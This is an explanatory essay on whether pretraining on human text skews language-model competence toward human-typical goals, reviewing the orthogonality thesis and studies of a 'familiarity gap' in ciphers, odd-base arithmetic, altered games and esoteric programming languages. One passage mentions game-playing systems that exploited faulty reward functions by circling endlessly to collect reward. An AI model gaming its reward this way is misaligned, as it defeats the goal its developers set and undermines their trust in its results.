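# Whether pretraining on human data yields competence skewed toward human-typical goals

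## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire their abilities in two stages. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict a very large body of recorded data, mostly text that people wrote. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then uses examples, ratings or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that acts over many steps. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist at OpenAI, describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large corpus.

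People wrote the data that models are pretrained on, and they wrote mostly about things that people want. The competence a model takes from this data might extend to any objective, or it might be concentrated on objectives that people already pursue and describe. The first possibility fits an older claim about artificial minds, that an agent's capability and its goals are independent. A model that has gone through both stages seems to support that claim, since it can draft a will and then speak as the swindler who forges it, but the human origin of the data is a reason to doubt the claim.

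An objective defines success on a task. It can be an instruction, a score, or a reward function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number for the system to maximize. A human-typical objective is one that people commonly pursue or write about, such as winning a lawsuit or lowering a heating bill. An unrepresented objective is rare or absent in the training data. The extreme case is an alien objective, which no person would pursue.

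### The orthogonality thesis and its three readings

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of the older claim, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a step toward something else. For someone who saves money to buy a boat, sailing is closer to a final goal than the money is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so a highly intelligent agent can want nothing that a sensible person would think worth wanting. One of the paper's examples is an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

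Bostrom allows that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. A more important caveat, in a footnote, is that the thesis claims only that almost every pairing of intelligence and goal is logically possible, not that any given pairing is easy to build. The thesis can therefore be read in at least three ways, and pretrained models are much more relevant to some than to others.

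The possibility reading requires only that each goal have at least one suitable agent among all possible designs. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment theory, states that the claim does not cover every architecture or every way of constructing agents. No failure by a language model could refute this version of the thesis, because some other design might succeed.

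Arbital also sets out a strong form, which can be called the equal-difficulty reading. Under this reading, an agent that pursues a goal faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. In Arbital's example, if aliens paid people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so an agent that simply wants paperclips should do at least as well. Some goals are too hard for anyone, such as making a certain digital fingerprint (a SHA512 hash) of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. Arbital gives this as a goal that nobody could work out how to achieve, however much they were paid. The strong form doesn't imply that an agent would succeed at such a goal, only that a goal's strangeness doesn't make it harder to pursue.

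The switching reading concerns a single running system. The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, the ability to build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, the ability of one system to switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. The clearest case of runtime orthogonality is a planning program with detachable parts. A world model predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function ranks those consequences, and a planner picks the highest-ranked plan. If the reward function is replaced, the same program pursues a different goal equally well. Many trained systems lack this structure because they learn their behaviour for one reward function and may behave very badly under another. The essay attributes this to the trade-offs of full generality, citing the no-free-lunch theorem (roughly, that no method does best on every possible problem).

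None of the readings is the statistical claim that an agent's intelligence provides no evidence about its goals, although the word "orthogonal" can easily suggest it.

### Why pretrained models look like evidence for the thesis

A model that predicts human text has to predict writers with opposing goals. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer use the same law and facts in their closing speeches, and the toxicology that helps a doctor treat a poisoning would also help a poisoner. The same knowledge therefore serves many objectives, and changing the instructions is enough to redirect it from one to another. From the outside, this resembles the planning program with its replaceable reward function. It seems to support even the switching reading, which requires more of a single system than the other two readings do.

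In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues from training instead of prompting. Dung claims that developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function, provided that the rewards do not come too rarely. Even large models capable of sophisticated processing can learn to maximise something as simple as a game score. Some game-playing systems with faulty reward functions, for example, became very good at collecting rewards by moving in circles indefinitely, even though those rewards corresponded to no meaningful goal.

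These arguments are weaker than they look when the claim is about arbitrary objectives. People chose the tasks on which they see pretrained models succeed, so those tasks reflect the same human aims as the training text. Many such successes are therefore compatible with a model that is competent only at tasks people care about. Dung's examples avoid this problem but raise another, because a classic game-playing system gets its skill from the reward, whereas a language model gets much of its skill from predicting people before it is trained on any reward. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions can produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If they can't, only some reward functions can produce complex abilities, which limits the goals that systems with those abilities can have.

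Pretraining also casts doubt on the claim in Bostrom's paper that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values and dispositions. The claim is plausible for a system that engineers program from scratch. But a base model can already imitate human aims in great detail, so giving it a single simple goal may take more work than giving it human-like ones.

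### Why to expect a skew

The expectation of a skew comes from the arithmetic of pretraining. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The penalty is the surprisal of the token that actually follows, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token to which it gave one eighth costs three. The pretraining loss, as Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets it out, is the average surprisal over the data. As a sum over possible pieces of text x, it is

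L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p(x) is the frequency of x in the data and q(x) is the probability that the model assigns to it. Textbooks call this quantity cross-entropy, and log-perplexity is another name for it.

Every term is multiplied by p(x), so the total loss is the sum of the average losses on each kind of text, weighted by that kind's share of the tokens. An improvement on one kind of text therefore counts in proportion to how common that kind is.

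Suppose one skill takes up 1 token in 1,000 and another takes up 1 token in 10 million. If the model improves at both by one bit per relevant token, doubling the probability it gives to the right answer, the improvement on the common skill lowers the overall loss by 0.001 bits and the improvement on the rare skill lowers it by 0.0000001 bits. Since training adjusts the model in whatever direction lowers the loss, the pressure to learn the common skill is about 10,000 times stronger.

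*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory of learning on this kind of weighting. In this theory, a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, or quanta, and the network learns the most used ones first. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, with a few very common skills and a long tail of rare ones, then the loss should fall as a power law as models and datasets grow, which is what developers observe. There was tentative evidence from real language models, in which the frequencies of automatically extracted skills roughly fitted the theory. Another assumption of the theory, spelled out in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), is that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. On that assumption, the rare skill in the example takes 10,000 times as long to learn.

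*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a version of the theory in which a skill needs some minimum number of distinct tokens that exercise it, and repeated passes over one corpus create no new rare skills. If the minimum were 100,000 tokens, for illustration, a skill exercised by one token in 1,000 would need a corpus of 100 million tokens, and a skill exercised by one in 10 million would need a trillion. A large enough corpus will still contain ample practice at things that almost nobody does.

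A larger model does not necessarily learn rarer tasks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports experiments on small networks, between 8 and 128 units wide, which learned tasks in order of how useful they were for lowering the loss. When the task frequencies were steeply skewed, the networks used their width to further refine the leading tasks instead of learning the rarer ones. These networks are far smaller than a language model, but the result fits the loss formula, under which a small gain on a common task can outweigh a large gain on a rare one.

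Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, however. *Physics of Skill Learning* finds that the quanta theory usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training, and offers a rival model that seems to match published results better on this point. Skills also build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work on language-model checkpoints in which models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that use them. A letter defending a beekeeper under Maltese planning law is extremely rare, but it draws on grammar, legal argument and some knowledge of bees, all of which are common. The relevant frequency is that of the reusable parts, so an objective can be very rare as a whole and still be easy to learn. The skew should be largest where an objective needs a component that no common task uses.

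The loss reaches its minimum when q(x) equals p(x) everywhere, so a model with unlimited capacity, data and training time would predict rare text as accurately as the data allow. The skew therefore comes from limits on training and does not follow from the formula alone. For text that never occurs, however, p(x) is zero and the term drops out of the sum, so any competence has to come from what the model learned from other text.

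Post-training could correct the skew, because developers can reward an objective even if it rarely appears in text. Post-training clearly accounts for much of the recent progress. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though the models are almost three years apart. The blog concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Pretraining has since sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before. For open-weight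 models, whose weights anyone can download, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that when base-model perplexity stays the same, scores on a general index of capabilities still rise 52% as fast as they do at the open-weight frontier.

So perhaps half of the progress among those open models comes from outside pretraining. None of these figures measures whether the gains extend to unrepresented objectives. OpenAI measured perplexity on a sample of its own code. If a skill takes up 1 token in 10 million, a gain of a full bit on each of those tokens would change any such average by less than a millionth of the recent yearly fall. Post-training is a second filter in favour of human aims, because developers choose most of what they reward to meet customer demand.

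A reader commenting on *Orthogonality is expensive* hypothesizes that foundation models (large pretrained models) are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible under the training distribution, and so any goal that humans would plausibly have. The commenter guesses that some of this flexibility remains when developers add training on outcomes. If this is right, pretrained models have broad but limited orthogonality, and tests should be able to detect the limit.

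### The familiarity gap

The test should measure the familiarity gap, which is the difference in success rate between a familiar and an unfamiliar version of a task of equal inherent difficulty. A model that solves 90% of the problems in the familiar version and 60% in the unfamiliar one has a gap of 30 percentage points. If the equal-difficulty reading held for pretrained models, the gap would be zero. If their competence is skewed, the gap should be positive, widen as the objective becomes rarer, and narrow with relevant practice.

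Researchers can learn as much from what closes a gap as from its size. If a paragraph of explanation is enough, the model already had the competence and only needed a prompt to use it. If the model needs thousands of training examples, it probably lacked the competence, or had it only in a form tied to the familiar case. Scores can also mislead. A model that gets nearly everything right, or nearly everything wrong, shows no gap even if its competence is skewed. And once researchers publish a test, it may end up in the next model's training data and no longer be unfamiliar. If the gap closes for that reason, the result doesn't predict how the model will do on other unfamiliar tasks.

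An objective can be unfamiliar in three ways, which should be treated separately. Suppose a planner schedules a bakery's deliveries. In the familiar version, it finds the cheapest route and writes it in English, so that customers get their bread. The medium is unfamiliar if the planner must write the same route in a notation that someone invented last week. The rules or success condition are unfamiliar if the plan is in ordinary English but counts only when every stop has a longer name than the stop before. The end is unfamiliar if the planner does everything a competent bakery does, in plain English and with ordinary accounts, but does it to move as many loaves as possible past the town clock, whether or not anyone eats them.

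Rules and ends can vary independently, though they are easy to confuse because a change of end usually changes what counts as success. A student may follow absurd exam rules for the ordinary purpose of passing, and a fanatic may follow every ordinary rule of business for an absurd purpose. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so strictly it concerns unfamiliar ends, but experimenters can set up and score tasks with an unfamiliar medium or rule much more easily. If a model performed much worse in an invented notation, that would show that its competence depends on familiar material, but not by itself that it is worse at serving strange ends.

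Instrumental convergence gives some reason to expect a smaller gap for ends. This thesis, which Bostrom's paper pairs with the orthogonality thesis, holds that a wide range of final goals call for similar intermediate steps, such as staying in operation long enough to achieve anything. The loaf-mover needs flour, drivers and a bank account, and human text is full of advice about all of them. But human text lacks practice in ranking outcomes by the number of loaves that pass a clock. This may matter little when the loaves are easy to count, but a lot when the strange end conflicts with every familiar judgement about what a good plan looks like.

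### Other explanations of a gap

A model may do worse on the unfamiliar version of a task because that version is harder, rather than because its objective is rare in the training data. An experimenter who changes a rule can lengthen the calculation or remove a shortcut without noticing, and then even an agent never trained on human text would do worse. Arbital's hash example is the extreme case, since its goal is arbitrarily strange but hopeless for reasons unrelated to the strangeness. Experimenters can guard against differences in difficulty by translating the familiar version step for step into the unfamiliar one, or by counting the operations each requires. Human scores are a less reliable control, because people have also practised the familiar version.

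Missing tools could also explain a gap in performance. A model works inside a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act, and developers build harnesses for the jobs that customers bring. A familiar programming task may come with a way to run the program and read the error messages, while the unfamiliar version comes with neither, so the model fails for lack of feedback. Researchers can test this by giving the model the same tools for both versions. If the gap closes, the model could have pursued the unfamiliar objective all along, although the tools may have been missing because few people share that objective.

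Post-training can also discourage the behaviour that a task requires. Developers train assistants to be honest and helpful and to refuse certain requests, and this training is likely to discourage them from pursuing an objective that no decent person would pursue. A low score then reflects reluctance as much as inability. Refusals are easy to count, but a half-hearted attempt is harder to tell from an incompetent one. Comparing the assistant with its base model helps, but base models follow instructions poorly, so a low score from one may reflect a misunderstanding of the task. Further training to remove the discouragement also helps, but it may teach the missing skill along with the willingness to use it, leaving the original model's competence unknown.

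## Ciphers, arithmetic and chess with unusual answers or rules

The first controlled tests of the familiarity gap used small puzzles, such as decoding a message or adding two numbers. Developers have no reason to train a model to refuse these, so reluctance is unlikely to explain a low score.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, on eleven such tasks. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it, and the "embers" are the traces this training leaves when a model does something else. The researchers expected accuracy to depend on how common the task is in internet text, how probable the right answer is as a piece of text and, to a lesser extent, how probable the input is.

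### Likely and unlikely answers to a cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. People on online forums often use rot-13, which shifts by 13 places, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. To decode it, the reader moves each letter back 13 places.

The message "Gur png fng ba gur zbc" decodes to "The cat sat on the mop". In the first word, G goes back to T, u to h and r to e, and in the last, z goes back to m, b to o and c to p. Someone who decodes every letter will get this right without knowing any English, but someone who decodes as far as the m and then guesses will write "mat", which would have been "zng" in code.

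McCoy and colleagues explain why a language model is prone to the second kind of reading. The model has to find the most probable output for a given input, and by Bayes' rule that probability is proportional to a product of two others:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor, the likelihood, is the probability of the coded text if the candidate were the true message. The second, the prior, is the probability of the candidate as text before anyone looks at the code. For a perfect decoder, the likelihood is 1 for "mop" and 0 for "mat", so the prior makes no difference. But a trained network seldom gives any candidate a probability of exactly zero.

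Suppose that "mat" is 1,000 times as probable as "mop" at the end of that sentence, and that the model's likelihood is 0.9 for "mop" and 0.01 for "mat". The letters favour "mop" by 90 to 1, but once the prior is included, the odds are about 11 to 1 for "mat". The same decoder would almost never have gone wrong if the true ending had been "mat", so it would look excellent on likely sentences but poor on unlikely ones. A sharper decoder, with a likelihood of 0.0001 for "mat", would favour "mop" by 9 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it computed these two factors, not that it does so internally.

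"Embers of Autoregression" tested whether GPT-4 decodes a cipher more accurately when the answer is a likely sentence. The test used 100 sentences from an online news service and an unlikely version of each, made by having another language model replace some words with improbable ones of the same length and then shuffling the words. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences from rot-13 and 13% of the unlikely ones.

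As expected, GPT-4's mistakes tended toward likely text. Given the encoded version of "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", it answered "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". Both wrong words have the same number of letters as the right ones, so GPT-4 seems to have taken some information from the code and filled in the rest with plausible English. Even when it only had to write a list of words in reverse order, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one.

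The models also did worse on rare rules. Rot-2, which shifts each letter by two places, is no harder than rot-13, but rot-13 is about 60 times as common in internet text, and both models did much better on it. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from rot-13, but from rot-2 it produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

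McCoy and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the models make these errors because they process text in tokens and may not have access to the letters. When asked to spell 1,000 words that each form a single token, GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of them correctly. The researchers used plain prompts in most of their experiments and acknowledged that more sophisticated prompting can raise the scores substantially. They claimed that rare tasks and unlikely answers are harder for a language model, not that they are impossible.

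### Base 9 and swapped chess pieces

A model might also fail at a rare rule because it misunderstood the instruction. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed one background condition in each of eleven tasks but kept the general method of solution the same. To check for misunderstanding, they paired each altered task with a much easier question that a model could answer only if it had understood the change. They tested four models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest.

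The arithmetic task was to add two-digit numbers in different bases. Base 9 has no digit 9, and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 27 and 35, one first adds 7 and 5. The result is twelve, or one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. Then 2, 3 and the carried 1 make 6, and the answer is 63. As with the cat and the mop, the correct answer is close to a much more familiar one, here the base-10 sum, 62. For the easy question, Wu and colleagues asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, 20 comes after 18.

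GPT-4's scores, as percentages, were these:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Working step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Easy question (next number) | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 got the easy question right 90% of the time in base 9, so misunderstanding can account for only a small part of the fall from 100% to 23.4%. Inherent difficulty is not a good explanation either. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average, but GPT-4 did better in base 16, which has six extra digits, than in base 11. It did better in the more common bases, since programmers use 8 and 16 and hardly anyone uses 9 or 11.

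The sixteen worked examples closed most of the gap. Sixteen sums are very few to learn addition from, so GPT-4 probably already had most of the skill but failed to apply it. Wu and colleagues emphasised the remaining gap more, because the gains were levelling off as they added examples. They also found that accuracy fell much more in base 9 than in base 10 as the numbers got longer. With four-digit numbers and no worked examples, GPT-4 still scored 83.4% in base 10 but only 14.6% in base 9. This fits with GPT-4 partly recalling sums in base 10 but having to calculate them in base 9.

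In the chess task, the model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. Half of the 400 openings were, so guessing would score about 50%. Working step by step, GPT-4 scored 87.8% with the ordinary starting position. Wu and colleagues then swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, an arrangement allowed in the variant Chess960, and GPT-4's score fell to 53.6%. It answered correctly every time they asked where the knights and bishops now stood, but made almost no use of this information in judging the moves.

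Their version of SET, a card game, comes closer to a change of objective, because the cards stayed the same and only the definition of a set changed. Three cards normally form a set if they are all alike or all different in each of colour, shape, shading and number of symbols. In the altered game, the rule was the same for the first three features, but exactly two of the cards had to have the same number of symbols. GPT-4 found the missing card every time under the ordinary rule. Under the altered rule, it found the card 21% of the time when it answered directly and 61% when it worked step by step.

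### The gap in reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained through rewards to work through a problem in a hidden chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on the model.

With o1, the gap between common and rare rules nearly disappeared. Earlier models had done far worse at forming an acronym from the second letter of each word than from the first, but o1 scored 99.9% on the rare version and 100% on the common one. It also did about equally well on the common and rare versions of four other tasks. Scores this high could hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.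 In the cipher task, it handled shifts of 13 and 12 places about equally well when the answer was a very likely sentence, but did worse with 12, the rarer shift, when the answer was less likely.

The advantage for likely answers was more persistent. In the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4. The gap was wider for o1 in percentage points (45, against 38 for GPT-4) but smaller as a ratio. GPT-4 was about four times as accurate on the most likely sentences as on the least likely, and o1 was about twice as accurate.

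Some of the gap had also shifted from accuracy to the length of o1's reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users but reported its length in tokens. In all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more on the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than on the common ones, even though its accuracy was almost the same. The other three pairs of tasks showed little difference in length. An accuracy score alone can therefore hide a model's sensitivity to familiarity when the model uses more tokens on the unfamiliar version.

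McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect survived. The model also writes its chain of thought by prediction, with the same bias toward likely text, and it may favor reasoning that ends in a plausible-looking answer. The researchers mention running Python code as a possible remedy. A shift cipher takes only a line or two of code, and the code works equally well whether the output is likely or unlikely text. On this task, then, the lack of a tool for running code could account for much of the remaining gap.

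The 2026 paper *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* tested OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 on positions of varying familiarity under the ordinary rules. With a moderate amount of reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in familiar positions but proposed them in 12.4% of the most unfamiliar ones. Reasoning helped in every condition. In familiar positions, going from minimal to moderate reasoning cut the average loss per move, as judged by a chess engine, from about 0.56 pawns to 0.09.

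The paper takes the remaining gap as a sign that the models may rely more on recalling patterns than on reasoning from first principles. But by 2025, about 88% of GPT-5's moves in the most unfamiliar positions were legal, slightly more than the 86% GPT-4o had reached in familiar ones.

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that small open models still have trouble with altered questions. In its test, a model answers a question, answers it again with one fact changed, and then answers a third time after reversing the change. The first and third answers should agree, so the method needs no answer key for the altered version. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, most models were correct more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues attribute to memorized shortcuts. On short programs, the pattern was the opposite.

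One of their illustrations, though, shows how such tests can penalize sound reasoning. It asks whether 6 would be divisible by 2 if 6 were a prime number, and a model that rejects the premise may be reasoning well.

### Whether people do any better

Most people would also add more slowly and less accurately in base 9, and a club chess player would make mistakes if the knights and bishops swapped places. The gap may therefore be an ordinary effect of practice and not specific to systems trained to predict text.

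Wu and colleagues accept that people may do worse on the unusual versions when time is short, but they hypothesize that people would not necessarily do worse with ample time to reason and revise. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what someone can do in principle, and performance, which is what they manage on a given occasion. On this view, people have the general competence but sometimes need time to show it. Wu and colleagues also address the objection that a model will obviously do better on what it has seen more often. They reply that an ideal learner would have acquired the general concept of addition, which works in any base.

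The reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. When it could reason before answering, o1 formed the rare acronyms almost perfectly, much as Wu and colleagues expect a person would with enough time. GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 arithmetic rose from 38.6% to 88.4% after it was shown a few worked examples. Wu and colleagues conceded in a footnote that their main tests may have understated what the models could do.

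But a resemblance to people would not remove the skew. It would mean that practice skews human competence too. The comparison with people matters more for the equal-difficulty reading of the orthogonality thesis, because Arbital's argument for that reading appeals to what people could do if aliens paid them enough. Someone offered a fortune for correct sums in base 9 would slow down, check each column and get them right. A model that closes the gap by reasoning for longer meets the same standard, but o1 did not meet it on unlikely sentences in cipher.

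### Games with the winning condition reversed

The tests so far mostly changed a rule, a notation or a starting position. A closer analogue of a changed goal would alter only what counts as winning. Mathematicians already study such games. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from piles, and whoever makes the last move wins in normal play but loses under the misère convention. *Word Subtraction Games*, a 2026 mathematics paper, defines the misère version of its own game in the same way, keeping the legal moves and changing only the winning condition.

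Chess variants are less suitable. In losing chess, players try to lose all their pieces, but the usual rules also force them to capture whenever they can, so the available moves change along with the goal. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used Horde, a variant in which Black has a different objective. But White has only pawns in Horde, so the position is unfamiliar too, and the study tested chess networks rather than general language models.

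The best test of a reversed goal comes from *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026). Alam gave 14 models that accept both images and text the final positions of games of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes, and asked who had won or who had lost. Each prompt stated either the ordinary rule or its reverse. Under the reversed rules, for example, a player who got three in a row at tic-tac-toe lost, and the player with fewer pieces at Reversi won. Both conditions used the same positions, and guessing would score 50%.

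When the models answered directly, they averaged 67.1% under the ordinary rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones, barely better than guessing. The gap remained, at 69.2% to 58.6%, when Alam replaced the picture with a board drawn in text characters, so difficulty reading the picture was not the cause. All 14 models except Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse under the reversed rules.

Alam then replaced the words "winner" and "loser" with the made-up labels KAP and POM. A prompt might now state that the player with fewer pieces is KAP and ask who is KAP. The model still has to make the same comparison, but the gap shrank from 14.6 points to 2.3. When Alam added that KAP means a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one, the gap rose again to 12.7. The models could therefore apply the unusual criterion about as well as the usual one, as long as nothing in the prompt connected it with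 winning. A learned association between having more pieces and doing well had interfered. Models may have the same trouble with an unusual goal that conflicts with familiar judgements about what is good, even if the calculation it requires is easy.

Step-by-step reasoning closed the gap for the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It averaged 88.0% under the ordinary rules and 76.4% under the reversed ones when answering directly, but scored between 99% and 100% in every game under both sets of rules when it reasoned first. Alam limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so its reasoning ran to at most a page or two, compared with one word for a direct answer.

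Smaller models could reason their way to the familiar answer instead. In Reversi, a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 working step by step scored 85.8% under the ordinary rule and 20.7% under the reversed one. A score so far below 50% means that it could read the board but usually applied the ordinary rule. With the made-up labels, it scored 84.4% under the reversed rule.

Alam also gave small models further training on these games. Training on the ordinary rule improved their accuracy under that rule but lowered it under the reversed rule, and training on the reversed rule had the opposite effect. When Alam trained them on both rules in tic-tac-toe and Reversi, they improved under both rules in the other two games. This suggests that rewarding only familiar objectives could make a model worse at their opposites, and that some variety in the objectives could prevent this. However,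 the experiment was narrow and used small models, so it can't establish what happens in commercial post-training.

These models were judging finished games, which is easier than playing toward a reversed goal. It also leaves their own aim unchanged, since the task in both conditions is to answer a question correctly. Playing adds a complication, because a reversed game can be harder in itself. According to *An Investigation of Partizan Misere Games*, a 2010 thesis, almost all intuitions from normal play fail under the misère convention. For instance, a second player facing two mirrored copies of a game can guarantee the last move by copying every move, which wins in normal play but loses under the misère convention.

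Nim largely avoids this complication. The winning strategy is the same under both conventions until a move would leave only piles of one object. The misère player then leaves an odd number of piles instead of an even number. Language models also play Nim fairly well. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that they handled it more reliably than tic-tac-toe, a much more familiar game, and suggests this is because Nim has a compact formula for the best move, whereas tic-tac-toe requires reasoning about positions. However, this compares two games, not two goals for the same game.

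*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether copies of a model that debate their moves play better when each gets a different prompt. The models played Nim and a variant called Fibonacci Nim under both conventions, but the analysis compares the prompts, not the conventions. There still appears to be no controlled measurement of how much worse a current language model plays when only the goal is reversed.

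## Programs in languages that almost nobody uses

A task is easier to separate from its medium in programming than in ciphers or board games. A sorting program does the same job in any general-purpose language, and a computer can check its output the same way in each. Programmers have invented some languages as jokes or challenges. These have complete rules and working interpreters (the software that runs a program) but almost no users.

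*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gives models the same 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five of these esoteric languages. The problems range from adding two integers to converting Roman numerals, with 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. A model solves a problem only if its program prints exactly the right output in all six tests. The strongest models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than nine in any esoteric language.

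| Language | What a program consists of | Public repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters that the computer crosses in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
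| Shakespeare | A play whose characters store numbers | 11 | 2.5% |

Each repository count is the number of code projects on GitHub, the main site for public code, that programmers had tagged with the language's name. Python had 684,596, about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. Sharma and Chopra add that languages like Brainfuck and Shakespeare have negligible commercial value, so AI developers have little reason to make up for the shortage of training data in post-training.

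### How a Brainfuck program works

Brainfuck's memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, with a pointer to the current cell. Two of the eight commands move the pointer right or left (`>` and `<`), two add or subtract 1 (`+` and `-`), and two read or print a single character (`,` and `.`). Square brackets enclose a loop that repeats until the current cell is zero. This line adds two numbers:

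`>[-<+>]<`

Suppose the first cell holds 5, the second holds 7, and the pointer is on the first. The opening `>` moves the pointer to the second cell, and because that cell isn't zero, the loop begins. Inside the loop, `-` lowers the 7 to 6, `<` moves back to the first cell, `+` raises the 5 to 6, and `>` returns to the second cell. After seven rounds, the second cell holds 0 and the first holds the sum, 12, so the loop ends and the last `<` moves the pointer back to the first cell.

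This is only a small part of the benchmark's problem of adding two integers, which Python can solve in one line. The input "5 7" arrives as three characters with the codes 53, 32 and 55, and the program has to print 12 as a "1" followed by a "2". One test adds 999 and 1, which is too much for a single cell, and others use negative numbers. A correct program therefore has to store each digit separately, carry from column to column and keep track of signs, without naming anything.

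### What examples and feedback achieved

Every prompt included documentation for the language, so the models didn't need to have memorized its commands. Sharma and Chopra compared five ways of prompting. The simplest gave only the documentation and the problem, and another added three solved examples. In the other three, an interpreter ran the model's program and the model could revise it up to five times. The model worked alone, with comments from a second model as critic, or in a team with separate planning, coding and criticism.

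Sharma and Chopra report that the examples raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The scores in their main table imply a smaller gain, about 0.25 points. The result is puzzling because an appendix lists the examples under the titles of easy problems in the benchmark, so a model could have gained up to 3.75 points by copying them.

A conference abstract for *EsoLang-Bench* draws the general conclusion that examples in a prompt mostly activate what a model learned in training rather than enable genuine learning. Examples have helped more when the new language resembles one the model already knows. Sharma and Chopra cite the workshop paper *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python.

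Feedback from the interpreter helped somewhat, but the critic did not. With interpreter feedback, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved nine problems in Befunge-98, the best score in the study. No model solved any problem above the easiest level in any esoteric language, regardless of method.

The models failed in two ways. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid programs, but many of them did the wrong thing, for example because it had miscounted the pointer's position. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70% and 100% of its attempts were not valid programs. Shakespeare programs are written as plays, and in some of its attempts characters spoke before they had come on stage.

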